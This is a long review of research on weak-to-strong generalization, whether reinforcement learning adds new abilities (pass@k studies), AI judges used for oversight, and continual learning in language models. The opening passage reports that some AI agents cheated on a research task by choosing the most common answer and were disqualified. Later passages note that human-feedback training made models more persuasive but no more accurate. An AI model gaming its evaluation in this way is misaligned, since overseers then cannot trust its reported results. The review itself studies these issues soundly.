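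The agents could submit as many attempts as they liked and see a score based on the correct answers, an advantage that people training a superhuman system would lack. Some agents cheated, for example by skipping the teacher and choosing the most common answer to each math problem, and the researchers disqualified those entries. One of the agents' ideas made no measurable difference when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system.

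### Passing on an improvement instead of the answers

A larger model can also benefit from what a smaller one learned through reinforcement learning. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) began with JustRL-1.5B, which is R1's smallest student after further reinforcement learning. JustRL-1.5B scored 51.3% on AIME 2024, while R1's 7-billion-parameter student scored 56.7%. Ordinary on-policy distillation from the smaller model lowered the larger model's score to about 50%.

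The new method, published in July, compares the small model before and after its reinforcement learning. Each token that the larger model considers gets the reward

log π_after(token) − log π_before(token)

where π is the probability that the small model gives the token. The reward is positive if practice made the token more likely. A penalty keeps the larger model from moving too far from its starting point.

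Suppose that at some point in a solution a model can either check its work or answer at once. Practice has raised the small model's probability of checking from 10% to 30%, while the larger model checks 40% of the time. Copying the small model would lower that to 30%. The new method multiplies the larger model's 40% by 30/10 and its 60% by 70/90, which gives 1.2 and 0.47. Scaled to add up to one, these become 72% and 28%, so the larger model checks more often. (This assumes a penalty of strength 1.)

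| Model | AIME 2024, before and after | AIME 2025, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, from reinforcement learning | 28.5% → 51.3% | 24.0% → 37.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, from the small model's change | 48.3% → 58.3% | 36.8% → 43.2% |
| R1's 7-billion student, from the same change | 56.7% → 63.1% | 40.5% → 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, from the same change | 72.5% → 77.6% | 65.6% → 68.8% |

The method also saves computing power. In a separate comparison, reinforcement learning took about 320 hours on 32 processors for the 7-billion-parameter model and 160 hours for a small one. Transferring the small model's change to the larger model took about 4 more hours on 8 processors, and the larger model generally did better than it did after the same number of steps of its own reinforcement learning.

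The reward becomes unreliable when the larger model writes text to which the small model assigns very low probability both before and after practice. Training on the first 2,000 tokens of each attempt therefore worked better than training on 6,000. The evidence also comes only from competition mathematics, where a computer can grade the answers, and this grader was the original source of the improvement. The difference between the two versions of the small model records what the grader rewarded, and a larger model can learn from that difference without taking on the small model's other limits.

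### Judging what one could not produce

People can also teach a stronger model by rating its answers, including ones they could not have written. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. The stronger model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

In an early success that Cunningham describes, Stiennon and colleagues trained a model to summarize text using people's ratings of summaries. People preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time, which Cunningham attributes to the raters' tacit knowledge. The comparison was not entirely fair, because the raters had explicit criteria that the people who wrote the summaries apparently had no incentive to meet.

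Human ratings become unreliable when wrong answers can seem right. Canavan and colleagues cite earlier research in which training on human feedback made models more convincing to people but no more accurate. The blog-post task shows a simpler limit, because people who are right only 60% of the time cannot reliably reward a model for being right 80% of the time.

The quality of human judgment also varies by subject. Wen, Ankner and colleagues trained two versions of an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, one using a reward model trained on human labels and the other using a reward model trained on the AI's own labels. They scored about the same on average. The version without human labels did better on chat and safety, while the other did better on math and coding, where the researchers suspect the human labels were more accurate. Another of Anthropic's reward models scored both versions,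 so the comparison depends on that model's accuracy.

Replacing human judges with AI ones does not yet solve the problem. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), human graders gave students' written mathematics the same mark 82% of the time, while no AI judge matched the experts' marks more than 38% of the time. The AI judges, which included GPT-5.2, often gave credit for reasoning that was missing from the students' work. Newer models may do better, but general ability is not always enough. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (October 2026) compared ways of building an AI judge of how well answers use sources. With guidance from experts, the judge's ranking of sources correlated at 0.76 with the experts' ranking. Judges that AI agents built without this guidance reached 0.59 and 0.27. Both studies treat the experts as correct, so neither could detect an AI judge that was better than the experts.

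Judging an answer is not always easier than producing one. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a model was 15.5 percentage points less accurate as a judge on questions where it had needed a user's feedback to correct a flawed answer than on questions where it could correct the answer by itself. AI judges also favor models that make the same mistakes as they do. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, for example, a judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate.

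### Would human teachers give the same results?

Burns and colleagues point out that small models may be poor stand-ins for human teachers. A base model has trained on an enormous amount of human writing but not on the mistakes of a particular small model, so it may find human mistakes much easier to predict. A student might therefore copy a human teacher's mistakes much more faithfully than a small model's, in which case the published results would be too optimistic.

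The students had also probably read correct answers to similar questions during pretraining. No text contains answers that are beyond every person, so a student's ability to produce them might be harder to bring out. Burns and colleagues found some evidence against this concern in image recognition. They used AlexNet, a weak classifier from 2012, to teach a network pretrained on unlabeled images, and the student did much better than AlexNet.

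They suggested testing the analogy by having third-grade children supervise a strong model. A clear result would require questions whose answers a computer can check, and which people usually get right but much less often than the model could. Researchers would then train three copies of the same base model, one on the people's labels, one on labels from a small model with the same accuracy, and one on the correct answers. If the first two copies closed a similar share of the gap between their teachers' accuracy and the third copy's, small models would be reasonable stand-ins for human teachers. If the copy taught by people stayed near their level while the copy taught by the small model rose well above its teacher, the first copy would be learning to reproduce human errors.

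The blog-post experiment came close to this test, and examples labeled by people failed to bring out the model's full ability. But there were only 48 examples, and 53.8% of the labels were correct, barely better than guessing. A better test would use thousands of labels and then repeat the training with ten times as many, since copying gets more exact with more data. Some questions should also require skills the model gained through practice with a grader, because it could not have learned those from human text.

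## Does practice after imitation add new abilities?

Reinforcement learning raises a language model's scores. It might do this by teaching the model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or only by making it reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, using what it had learned from its teachers. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers give a model many attempts at each problem before and after reinforcement learning.

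### Two curves that cross

The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems solved within k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

In this invented example, a base model and a version of it trained by reinforcement learning attempt the same 100 problems. The trained model always solves 40 of them, solves each of another 20 half the time, and never solves the rest. The base model always solves 18, solves each of another 57 in 3.5% of its attempts, and never solves the other 25.

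| Attempts per problem (k) | Trained model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20% |
| 8 | 60% | 32% |
| 32 | 60% | 57% |
| 64 | 60% | 69% |
| 256 | 60% | 75% |

The base model starts to solve more problems than the trained model at 38 attempts. This shows that practice removed some abilities, because there are at least 15 problems that the base model sometimes solves and the trained model never does. The trained model may still have gained new abilities, since the 60 problems it solves could include anywhere from none to all of the 25 that the base model never solves. To find out, researchers have to compare the models problem by problem.

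A crossing can also come from variety alone. A commenter in *Tsinghua paper: Does RL Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity* pointed out that many samples from a slightly worse but more varied model often beat many samples from a better one whose answers are all alike. Failing every attempt also doesn't prove that a model cannot solve a problem. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has about an 8% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

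### Base models that catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found crossings in almost every comparison. For mathematics, they compared base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families with versions trained directly by reinforcement learning. The tests ranged from grade-school to competition problems, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. They also tested programming and mathematics with pictures, using starting models that had already learned from demonstrations.

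The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then passed them. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, the largest base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the base model also solved nearly every problem that the trained model solved. During one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell.

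Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model sets the limit for current methods of reinforcement learning, and the six algorithms they tested gave similar results. Distillation did not have this limit, since R1's 7-billion-parameter student scored well above its base model however many attempts both had. The student could copy reasoning from a stronger model instead of learning only from its own attempts, as a model that practices alone must.

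Some later studies found similar results. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school problems that a small model got wrong before practice and right afterward. The base model, which had not yet practiced, solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Much of the improvement in short training runs came from better formatting, but longer training also modestly improved the reasoning.

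*Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared the base and trained models token by token. Where they disagreed most, the trained model's top choice was usually already among the base model's leading candidates. However, a series of small changes can lead to a solution that the base model would almost never write. If a solution depends on ten choices and the base model makes each one 10% of the time, it will make all ten once in 10 billion attempts, on average.

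### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the problem of guessing

The best-known test of practice without demonstrations is DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to its base model, V3, without first showing it any worked reasoning. Simple rules checked the final answers and the format. DeepSeek reported that accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and that the model began to write longer solutions and recheck its own steps. Its solutions also mixed languages and were hard to read, so DeepSeek added demonstrations when it trained the companion model R1.

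R1-Zero's base model was pretrained on a vast amount of human reasoning, including examples of people correcting themselves, so the "zero" in its name describes only the training that came afterward.

Yue and colleagues studied how much of the ability was new using a smaller reproduction, DAPO-Qwen-32B, whose developers trained the base model Qwen2.5-32B on 17,000 mathematics problems. On AIME 2024, it scored nearly 30 points higher than its base model when each had one attempt per problem, but it fell behind when both had many attempts.

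Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, reached the opposite conclusion about the same two models. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer about 64% of the time. They therefore counted an attempt as successful only if its reasoning was also correct. By this measure, DAPO-Qwen-32B stayed ahead of the base model on AIME 2024 and 2025 at up to 1,024 attempts, though the base model still caught up on easier tests.

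The objection matters, but it does not explain every crossing. Yue and colleagues had read the solutions to some of the hardest problems themselves. They found at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of 25 grade-school problems that a base model rarely solved, and for five of the six AIME problems with a clear verdict. These samples are small. Wen and colleagues covered far more attempts, but relied mainly on an 8-billion-parameter model to judge them and checked only some by hand.

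Programming is a better test because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. The results conflict there too. Wen and colleagues found that R1's 7-billion-parameter student scored higher after further reinforcement learning than before it on most versions of LiveCodeBench, even at large k. Yue and colleagues found that the starting models caught up, but they used different models and training methods.

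### Gains hidden by losses

Pass@k can fall even when a model gains new abilities, if it forgets more than it learns. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked individual problems while they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics. Early in training, the model became able to solve some problems that it had failed in all 256 attempts. As training continued, it became unable to solve a larger number of problems, so the total it could solve fell.

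They traced the losses to practice on problems the model could already solve. During training, a model typically makes eight attempts per problem. If one succeeds, the success rate is probably near 1/8, and the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts (pass@256) is already almost 100%. More practice on that problem cannot raise pass@256, but it makes the model's answers less varied. Between the 5th and 20th pass through the training problems, average accuracy on two difficult tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 dropped from 75.2% to 70.6%.

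When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the base model's. A model trained with GRPO normally learns nothing from eight failed attempts, but this version gave each failure a score of −1, which made the model less likely to repeat them. A more refined method raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of only three problems out of 30. On three larger tests, it matched the base model or beat it by less than half a point. These results are better evidence that developers can avoid the losses than that practice brings large gains.

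The order of training may also matter. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on grade-school problems. When the model was first trained on demonstrations, later reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32. Training order cannot be the whole explanation, since the mathematics models that Yue and colleagues tested had not been trained on demonstrations either. The curves for those models before and after reinforcement learning often crossed only beyond 32 attempts. Bansal and colleagues tried at most 32, so they may have missed a later crossing.

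In *MATH-Beyond*, Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) looked only for gains. They collected high-school mathematics problems that a model had failed to solve in 1,024 attempts, then gave the trained version of that model 1,024 attempts at each.

| Starting model | Further training | Problems it had failed | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1's 1.5-billion student | Reinforcement learning (three versions) | 115 | 6, 9 and 11 |
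| R1's 7-billion student | Reinforcement learning | 99 | 21 |
| Qwen3-4B base model | Distillation | 112 | 66 |
| Qwen3-8B base model | Distillation | 116 | 77 |

Practice slightly extended what these models could solve. The versions that solved 9 and 11 problems came from the same project, which trained its model for unusually long to test whether more practice would produce new abilities. The second version's extra training added only two problems. The starting models might have solved a few of these problems if given another 1,024 attempts.

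Distillation looks far better in this table, but the comparison is uneven because R1's students had already learned from a strong teacher and the Qwen3 base models had not. Distillation also requires a teacher that already has the ability, so this result doesn't show how the strongest model in a field improves.

### Combining skills that a model already has

Nobody knows exactly what a base model has read, which weakens mathematics tests of whether practice adds new abilities. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, avoided this problem by inventing functions that transform strings of letters. They first taught a model what each function did, then used reinforcement learning on problems that applied one function to the result of another. The model learned to combine functions in ways it had not seen and solved problems with more functions than it had practiced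 on. The skill also carried over to a different task for which the model knew only the separate operations. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these results.

Other researchers could not produce this skill through practice alone. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that could solve individual algebra problems did not learn to solve chains of them through reinforcement learning unless its earlier training had included some two-part examples. With those examples, practice extended the skill to chains of three to five parts.

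*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers an explanation for the disagreement. The task used two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit. Applying them in that order changes 41728 to 17284 and then to 47284. Each problem required two to four operations. The table shows results for Qwen3-1.7B, which in all three cases could carry out each operation perfectly before practice.

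| Combined examples seen before practice | Right in one attempt, before and after practice | Right at least once in 64, before and after practice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| 100 | 6% → 45% | 18% → 48% |
| 300 | 75% → 99% | 89% → 100% |

Without examples, the model never produced a complete solution, so there was nothing to reward. With 100 examples, it occasionally succeeded, and practice then increased the number of problems it could solve at all. With 300, practice mostly made it more reliable. The effect of practice thus seems to depend on how capable the model is when practice begins.

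One of Google's small models, Gemma-3-1B, behaved differently. It too had seen no combined examples and failed every test problem in 64 attempts, but after practice it was right 48% of the time. According to the training records, it could already solve 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before practice. Practice therefore built on a few lucky successes, although from the test results alone it would have seemed to create the ability.

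Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, provide the strongest evidence that practice can add new abilities. They trained a small model from scratch on an artificial language with simple rules for shortening strings, such as "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a". Under these rules, "bae" takes two steps to become "a". The model then had to reduce long strings to a single letter within 256 tokens, but the harder strings took too many steps to fit.

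On the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned shortcuts that never appeared in its original training, such as turning "bae" into "a" in one step. It found these gradually, first getting better at single steps and later combining them. It also reused them on new problems.

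Abdulsalam and colleagues trained a second model to imitate only those of its own attempts that reached the right answer. It improved faster at first than the model trained with reinforcement learning, but then leveled off and did not do as well. Imitating only the successes discards useful information from the grader about the failed attempts. Suppose a faulty step appears in two of four successful attempts and in all four failed ones. Imitation reinforces the step because it appears in some successes, while reinforcement learning discourages it because it is more common in failures.

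In a repeat of the test, Qwen3-4B had to simplify logical circuits. Before practice, it rarely solved circuits that were too long for the step-by-step method, even in 1,024 attempts. Afterward, it solved 57 of 160 within 16 attempts. It also used a shortcut that the training had never required, and applied it correctly to seven of nine circuits.

These problems were hard only because of the limit on length. Without that limit, the starting models could probably have solved many of them one step at a time. Practice taught the models to compress familiar steps, much as a mathematician turns a long derivation into a lemma. This is a gain because it lets them solve longer problems, but it is different from discovering a fact that nothing in the training data implied.

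On balance, the studies from 2026 suggest that the effect of practice depends on what the model can already do. Practice mainly makes a model more reliable on problems it already solves fairly often. It can also produce new combinations of skills if the problems require them and at least a few early attempts succeed.

### Models that write their own problems

If practice works best on problems that a model can only just solve, the model needs harder problems as it improves. In Absolute Zero, a method that Andrew Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2025, the model writes its own short programming puzzles and then tries to solve them. It might have to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples. Software runs the programs to check the answers.

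The model also earns a reward for writing useful puzzles. This reward is one minus the share of attempts that solve the puzzle, or zero if every attempt fails. A puzzle solved in two of eight attempts earns 0.75, and one solved in all eight earns nothing. As the model improves, it has to write harder puzzles to earn the same reward.

The method raised a 7-billion-parameter programming model's average accuracy on six mathematics tests from 23.9% to 39.1% without any puzzles written by people, so a model does not always need human problems to practice on. Average accuracy would also rise if the model only became more reliable, so the gain does not show that it acquired abilities its base model lacked. The software can check whether an answer is right but not whether a puzzle is instructive, and the reward favors merely convoluted puzzles as much as instructive ones.

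Self-play in Go solves the same problem more simply, because an opponent of equal strength is always a suitable challenge and the aim of the game never changes.

### Why reliability can amount to a new ability

The distinction between a new ability and a more reliable one is less sharp than the debate suggests. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would produce a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts. The claim that a base model "could already" solve a problem therefore means little without a limit on the number of attempts.

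Suppose one model finds a solution once in a million attempts of 10,000 tokens each, and another finds it every time. The first has to write 10 billion tokens on average to get one success, and someone has to pick it out from a million answers. The second needs 10,000 tokens and no grader, so for users, it is the only one that can solve the problem.

The difference grows in long tasks. If a task has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, the chance of completing it is the success rate per step raised to the 100th power.

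| Success rate per step | Chance of completing all 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003%, or about 1 in 38,000 |
| 95% | 0.6%, or about 1 in 170 |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

A model whose success rate on each step rises from 90% to 99.9% has learned no new steps, but it can now do a job that it almost never finished before. The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and permanent, so a model that notices and corrects its errors will do better than the table shows.

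A grader that can check every step gives a model another way to complete a 100-step task. A model that gets each step right only 20% of the time would complete all 100 steps by luck about once in 10⁷⁰ attempts. If it could check each step and retry until it succeeded, it would need only about 500 single-step attempts. A base model's rare successes are therefore useful when checking is easy and immediate. Practice is more valuable when nobody can check the work until the end, because the model has to get the intermediate steps right on its own.

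Pass@k studies compare a trained model with its base model, not with the people it learned from. People make slips too, and few could carry out hundreds of difficult steps without one. A model could therefore outperform them on long tasks just by being more reliable, even if somebody had already written down every kind of step it uses. But if the model lacks an idea that one necessary step requires, it will fail the task however reliably it does the other steps.

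### An experiment to separate the two readings

A decisive experiment would start with a base model whose entire training data the researchers know, as Abdulsalam and colleagues did for their small model. The test problems would require programs or formal proofs, which a computer can check and a model cannot get right by guessing. Each attempt would have a token limit high enough that the base model would not fail just because it ran out.

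The researchers would give the base model a million attempts at each problem, then another million at each one it failed, to measure how many more it would solve just by having more attempts. A copy of the model would practice on other problems with a grader. The important results would be the problems that the base model failed in all 2 million attempts and the trained copy solved within 16 attempts.

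For each of these, the researchers could use what Qu calls a handoff curve. They would give the base model the beginning of the trained model's solution, adding one step at a time, and measure how often it could finish. If its success rate rose gradually, the base model could already take each step, and practice had made the whole chain reliable. If the rate stayed near zero until one step and then jumped, the base model had lacked that step. Finding the same step in solutions to many problems would show that practice had added a general method.

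Finally, the trained model would go through further rounds of practice, each on harder problems. If practice only makes rare successes reliable, progress should stop once the model regularly solves the problems that the original base model could solve given millions of attempts. If practice also builds new methods, each round should enable the model to solve some problems that the previous model could not.

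## Can a model learn how to learn by copying a learner?

A model normally stops practicing with a grader when a company releases it, but people keep learning at work, and many surpass their teachers that way. Lasting improvement from experience while a system is in use is called continual learning. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, reports that Patel and Sutskever consider the lack of it a major obstacle to general-purpose AI, while Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is more optimistic.

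A language model copies text written by people who could learn, so it might pick up that ability too. In March 2026 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued that it cannot.

### A copy of a program that is still improving

Byrnes's example is the deep Q network, a 2013 program that learned Atari video games by trial and error. It uses one rule to choose its next move and another to change its parameters based on what happened. The longer it runs, the better it plays, without needing examples of good play. Suppose a transformer is trained to predict each move this program makes over a million steps as it learns the game Breakout, starting from random play. Researchers then fix the transformer's parameters and let it play. Byrnes does not expect the transformer to keep improving over the next 10 million moves and find strategies that the program never used in those million steps, as the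 program itself might if it kept running.

The program stores its progress in parameters that change at every step. The transformer would have to reproduce the effect of all those changes in its activations, the temporary numbers it computes as it reads. An imitator with unlimited computing power could search every possible program, find the learning rule and run it, but a transformer can find only what its layers can compute. Byrnes accepts that activations can imitate a few steps of learning. But he argues that the only practical way to know what a large learning algorithm does after millions of steps is to run it, and a system that runs it is no longer just imitating.

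This claim is narrow because it covers only a model that has learned by copying and whose parameters no longer change. Byrnes says he is not arguing that language models are stupid or that they cannot lead to superintelligence. He also does not address how much today's chatbots, which practice with graders too, depend on imitation. In the discussion that followed, he added two broader beliefs. He thinks no training method, including reinforcement learning, can give a model with fixed parameters this ability. He also thinks a closed group of language models could not invent useful concepts and train them into its own parameters. His argument about activations supports the first belief but does not cover systems that retrain themselves.

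### Textbooks for a model that has never seen a matrix

Byrnes proposes a test in which researchers remove linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from a language model's training text. After training, they put linear algebra textbooks in the model's context, the text it can read while it answers. The model passes if it can answer hard questions that the books do not answer directly and develop the subject further. Byrnes strongly predicts that it would fail, however long it reasoned.

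The concepts of linear algebra, such as matrices, determinants and eigenvectors, are explained in terms of one another, so a sentence from the middle of the book makes no sense to someone who doesn't know the rest. A student learns them in weeks or months because their brain changes as they study, whereas the model's parameters stay the same from the first page to the last.

A transformer also can do only a limited amount of work in sequence for each token, because it has a fixed number of layers. Each layer uses what the layer below computed for this token and the earlier ones, and a lower layer can't use the results of a higher one. If a model had 60 layers and needed ten to work out each new concept from the ones beneath it, then within one token it could understand a chain of at most six new concepts, each built on the one before.

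### Notes, stored activations and rewards

One critic, who agreed that current models would fail the test, replied that writing gets around this limit. Each token the model writes carries a result from the top layer back to the bottom, so a model with 60 layers can take up to 600,000 sequential steps in an answer of 10,000 tokens. The model can also write reminders for later use, such as where to look first if a certain bug recurs. It can work out what a matrix is and write an explanation that its lower layers can process quickly.

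The critic also argued that stored activations may serve much the same purpose as updated parameters. A transformer keeps activations from all the text it has read, and each new token can draw on them. After a good explanation, these activations may represent the idea of a matrix, and the next token can use that idea much as if it were in the parameters. Pretraining may not teach a model to use its stored activations in this way, but reinforcement learning could, by rewarding the model for writing analogies that suit it, trying several explanations and noticing when it has not understood. The critic admitted that this would be very inefficient, but said that the human progress that produced linear algebra was very inefficient too. Automating AI research might also require much less new understanding, because models already know so much of the field.

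Byrnes answered that notes are only more text. The textbooks already describe a matrix as a linear transformation, so one more explanation should not help. Notes help a person who has been learning while writing them. If a student could send finished notes back to the first day of the course, their earlier self would still need weeks to understand them. Byrnes thought no text, not even Arthur Cayley's notes from inventing matrices in the 1800s, could explain eigenvectors to such a model within one pass through its layers.

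Another participant pointed out that the most fully processed activations are in the upper layers, where they are not available to the lower layers at the next token. Information from the upper layers can reach the lower layers only through a written token, which holds far less. The critic agreed with this description but thought that models might manage anyway.

They disagree about whether restating a difficult concept well can make it easy. If a note defines the sixth concept in familiar terms that take ten layers to understand, the model has 50 layers left for the next step. If the model still has to work through the other five concepts to understand the definition, the note saves no layers. Some mathematics can be made easier this way, since people use formulas whose proofs they could not follow. We can't determine from the limit on layers how much of linear algebra is like this, so Byrnes's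 statement about every possible text is a prediction that needs testing.

Several participants also objected that the limit comes from the transformer architecture rather than from imitation. A network that passes its whole internal state from one step to the next could in principle store another learner's parameters in that state and update them. Byrnes agreed, but did not believe that training would ever produce a network that does this, or that it could run on a reasonable amount of compute.

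### Algorithm distillation

Researchers at DeepMind had already trained a model to copy learners. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, recorded reinforcement learning programs as they improved at many small tasks, then trained a transformer on these records. The method is behavior cloning, except that the transformer predicts each action from a history of several attempts at the task. The recorded program improves from one attempt to the next, so the transformer has to use earlier results to predict later actions.

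In one task, the agent had 20 moves to find an invisible goal in a room of 9 by 9 squares. With its parameters fixed, the transformer got better at finding goals in new positions over repeated attempts, and it needed less experience to do so than the program it had copied. A transformer trained only on expert play did poorly.

*Caution when interpreting DeepMind's in-context RL paper*, a critique that Byrnes cites, offers a simpler explanation. The tasks differ only in which of the 81 squares is the goal, so a model could do well by returning to the square where it last got a reward and otherwise wandering. This would also explain the transformer's speed, because the original program had to learn through slow parameter changes what the transformer had already learned in training. Expert play always ended in a reward, so a model trained on it never learned how to react when no reward came.

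Another test provides evidence of slightly more. The agent had 100 tries at ten levers, and the rewards were mostly under odd-numbered levers in training and under even-numbered ones in the test. The transformer adapted to this reversal better than an agent trained by reinforcement learning to adapt quickly. The transformer had evidently learned to follow rewards, not just to prefer certain levers. But the program it copied only needs to track the number of tries and the average reward for each lever, so there are no new concepts to build on.

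Byrnes compared such results to someone watching a friend take 20 tries to beat a video game opponent, then winning in two. The watcher has learned about the opponent, not how to learn. Byrnes suggested a test in which the records end well before the program stops improving, to see whether the transformer goes on to reach scores that the records do not contain. One participant reported a small version of this test. A small recurrent network trained on 50-step records of a lever-choosing program kept learning until step 100. Another participant cited a later study as a counterexample, then conceded that its graph did not show the student beating the best play in its records.

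### Learning a language from its own text

A model with fixed parameters can still learn a lot from a long context. In *Learning to Learn a Language*, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) trained a model with 300 million parameters on 150 billion tokens of meaningless data. Each sequence came from a different small random program, so the model could predict a sequence only by working out its pattern from the part it had already seen.

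The researchers then fixed the model's parameters and gave it Wikipedia text in six languages it had never seen. At first it guessed among the 256 possible bytes, which gives a loss of 8 bits per byte. After a million bytes, the loss had fallen to between 0.9 and 2.4 bits, depending on the language. A loss of 2.4 bits corresponds to giving the correct byte a probability of about 19%, compared with 0.4% for a guess. The model also learned to compare numbers. After 8,192 examples, it picked the larger of two three-digit numbers 97% of the time when one was half the other, and 68% when they were close.

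This weakens the belief that fixed parameters allow only shallow learning, but it does not show that copying a learner works, because the training data contained no learners. The model also differs from a standard transformer, since most of its layers carry a running state from token to token. In addition, predicting text is easier than using a new theory. The model never did better than chance on the binary digits of π, which a short program can generate. An ideal learner would eventually find that program, but this model could find only the kinds of pattern its training had prepared it for, much as Byrnes says of transformers in general.

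### Models with part of human knowledge left out

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have run the linear algebra test. The closest experiment is in *LittleLearner* (Li, Zeller and colleagues, 2026), which filtered a collection of web text down to material that American children meet by fifth grade. The researchers trained a model with 5 billion parameters on the remaining 88 billion tokens, and a matching model on unfiltered text. When asked about Schrödinger's cat, the filtered model answered that it is "a cat with two faces". The researchers then tried four ways of improving the filtered model's mathematics.

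| What the researchers changed | Up to fifth grade | Beyond fifth grade |
|---|---|---|
| Model size, from 0.6 to 5 billion parameters | Large gains | Some gain in grades 6 and 7, almost none in grade 8 |
| Reinforcement learning | Clear gains | Small gains |
| Three worked examples of each type of problem in the context | Modest gains | No gain |
| Written explanations in the context | No gain | No gain |

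Even with 1,024 attempts at each eighth-grade problem, the filtered model solved fewer than half as many as its twin. Practicing on problems from all grades helped it no more than practicing on elementary ones. That fits the earlier evidence that reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward.

These results agree with Byrnes's prediction, but this model was much more likely to fail the test than a leading model would be. Its context held a few examples rather than a textbook, and Li and colleagues note that a model this small may be worse at learning from context. The model was also better at dividing by multi-digit numbers than by single-digit numbers, even though children learn single-digit division first. This counts slightly against Byrnes's reasoning, because it means a model may not need to learn concepts in the order that people do.

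Results were similar for the model trained on text from before 1931. According to Levine and colleagues, every correct program that it and its smaller versions wrote was either a single line or a small change to an example. In one case, the model turned a program that encodes messages into one that decodes them by changing a plus sign to a minus. The models improved slowly with size, so it is unclear what a much larger one could do.

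Stronger models have been tested on learning from supplied text. *CL-bench* (February 2026) contains 1,899 tasks that require knowledge supplied in the context, which models should not have from pretraining. The best model tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5% of the requirements it examined to the supplied material, most of them to explicit statements, so the failures were not simply due to missing information. It also reports that twelve existing methods improved little on putting the full text in the prompt. GPT-5.1 is now several generations old, so its score is weak evidence about current models.

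### Systems that keep changing their parameters

None of these results shows that a system trained initially by copying must stop learning. AlphaGo Master began with human games and far surpassed human play because self-play kept changing its parameters. For language models, the hard part is deciding what to learn from ordinary use, which often provides no clear score, and adding it without damaging what the model already knows.

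Doc-to-LoRA, which the Japanese company Sakana AI presented in February 2026, makes such changes quickly. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves a model's parameters unchanged and trains a small correction to them. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters, a typical correction might have 65,536 numbers, 0.4% as many as the table. Finding them normally takes many training steps. Doc-to-LoRA uses a second network that has learned to read a document and immediately predict the correction that training would produce.

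Byrnes liked the idea but did not count it as real continual learning, which he defines as acquiring new ways of thinking that later learning can build on. A participant replied that much larger corrections might have room for that. Doc-to-LoRA removes one practical obstacle, the time it takes to move information from the context into the parameters, but it leaves open whether a model could stack hundreds of such corrections, each depending on the last.

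*What are the real problems of continual learning?*, an overview by an AI researcher, explains that large pretrained models forget much less when they learn something new than the small networks in earlier studies did. The weak point is now cumulative learning, in which each subject makes the next one easier, as it does for a mathematician. The overview suggests that combining notes, retrieval and self-distillation might be enough, or that developers may have to remove the sharp boundary between a model's context and its long-term learning. It adds that a model can reach new insights without learning as efficiently as a person.

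Some systems already learn during use. The coding company Cursor has retrained its Composer model on data from real use as often as every five hours. SICA, a coding agent that rewrites its own program but not its model's parameters, raised its score on a test of repairing software from 17% to 53%. Neither figure measures how much an agent improves over months in one job. To measure that, a company could give two copies of an agent the same year of work and erase one copy's notes and updates every night. The difference between their success rates in the last month would measure how much the other copy's learning had helped.

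A series of models can also learn even if no single version does. One participant in the discussion proposed treating successive releases as one learner, since developers train each new version partly on what happened with the previous one. This learning is slow and comes in large steps, and people make many of the decisions about what to keep.

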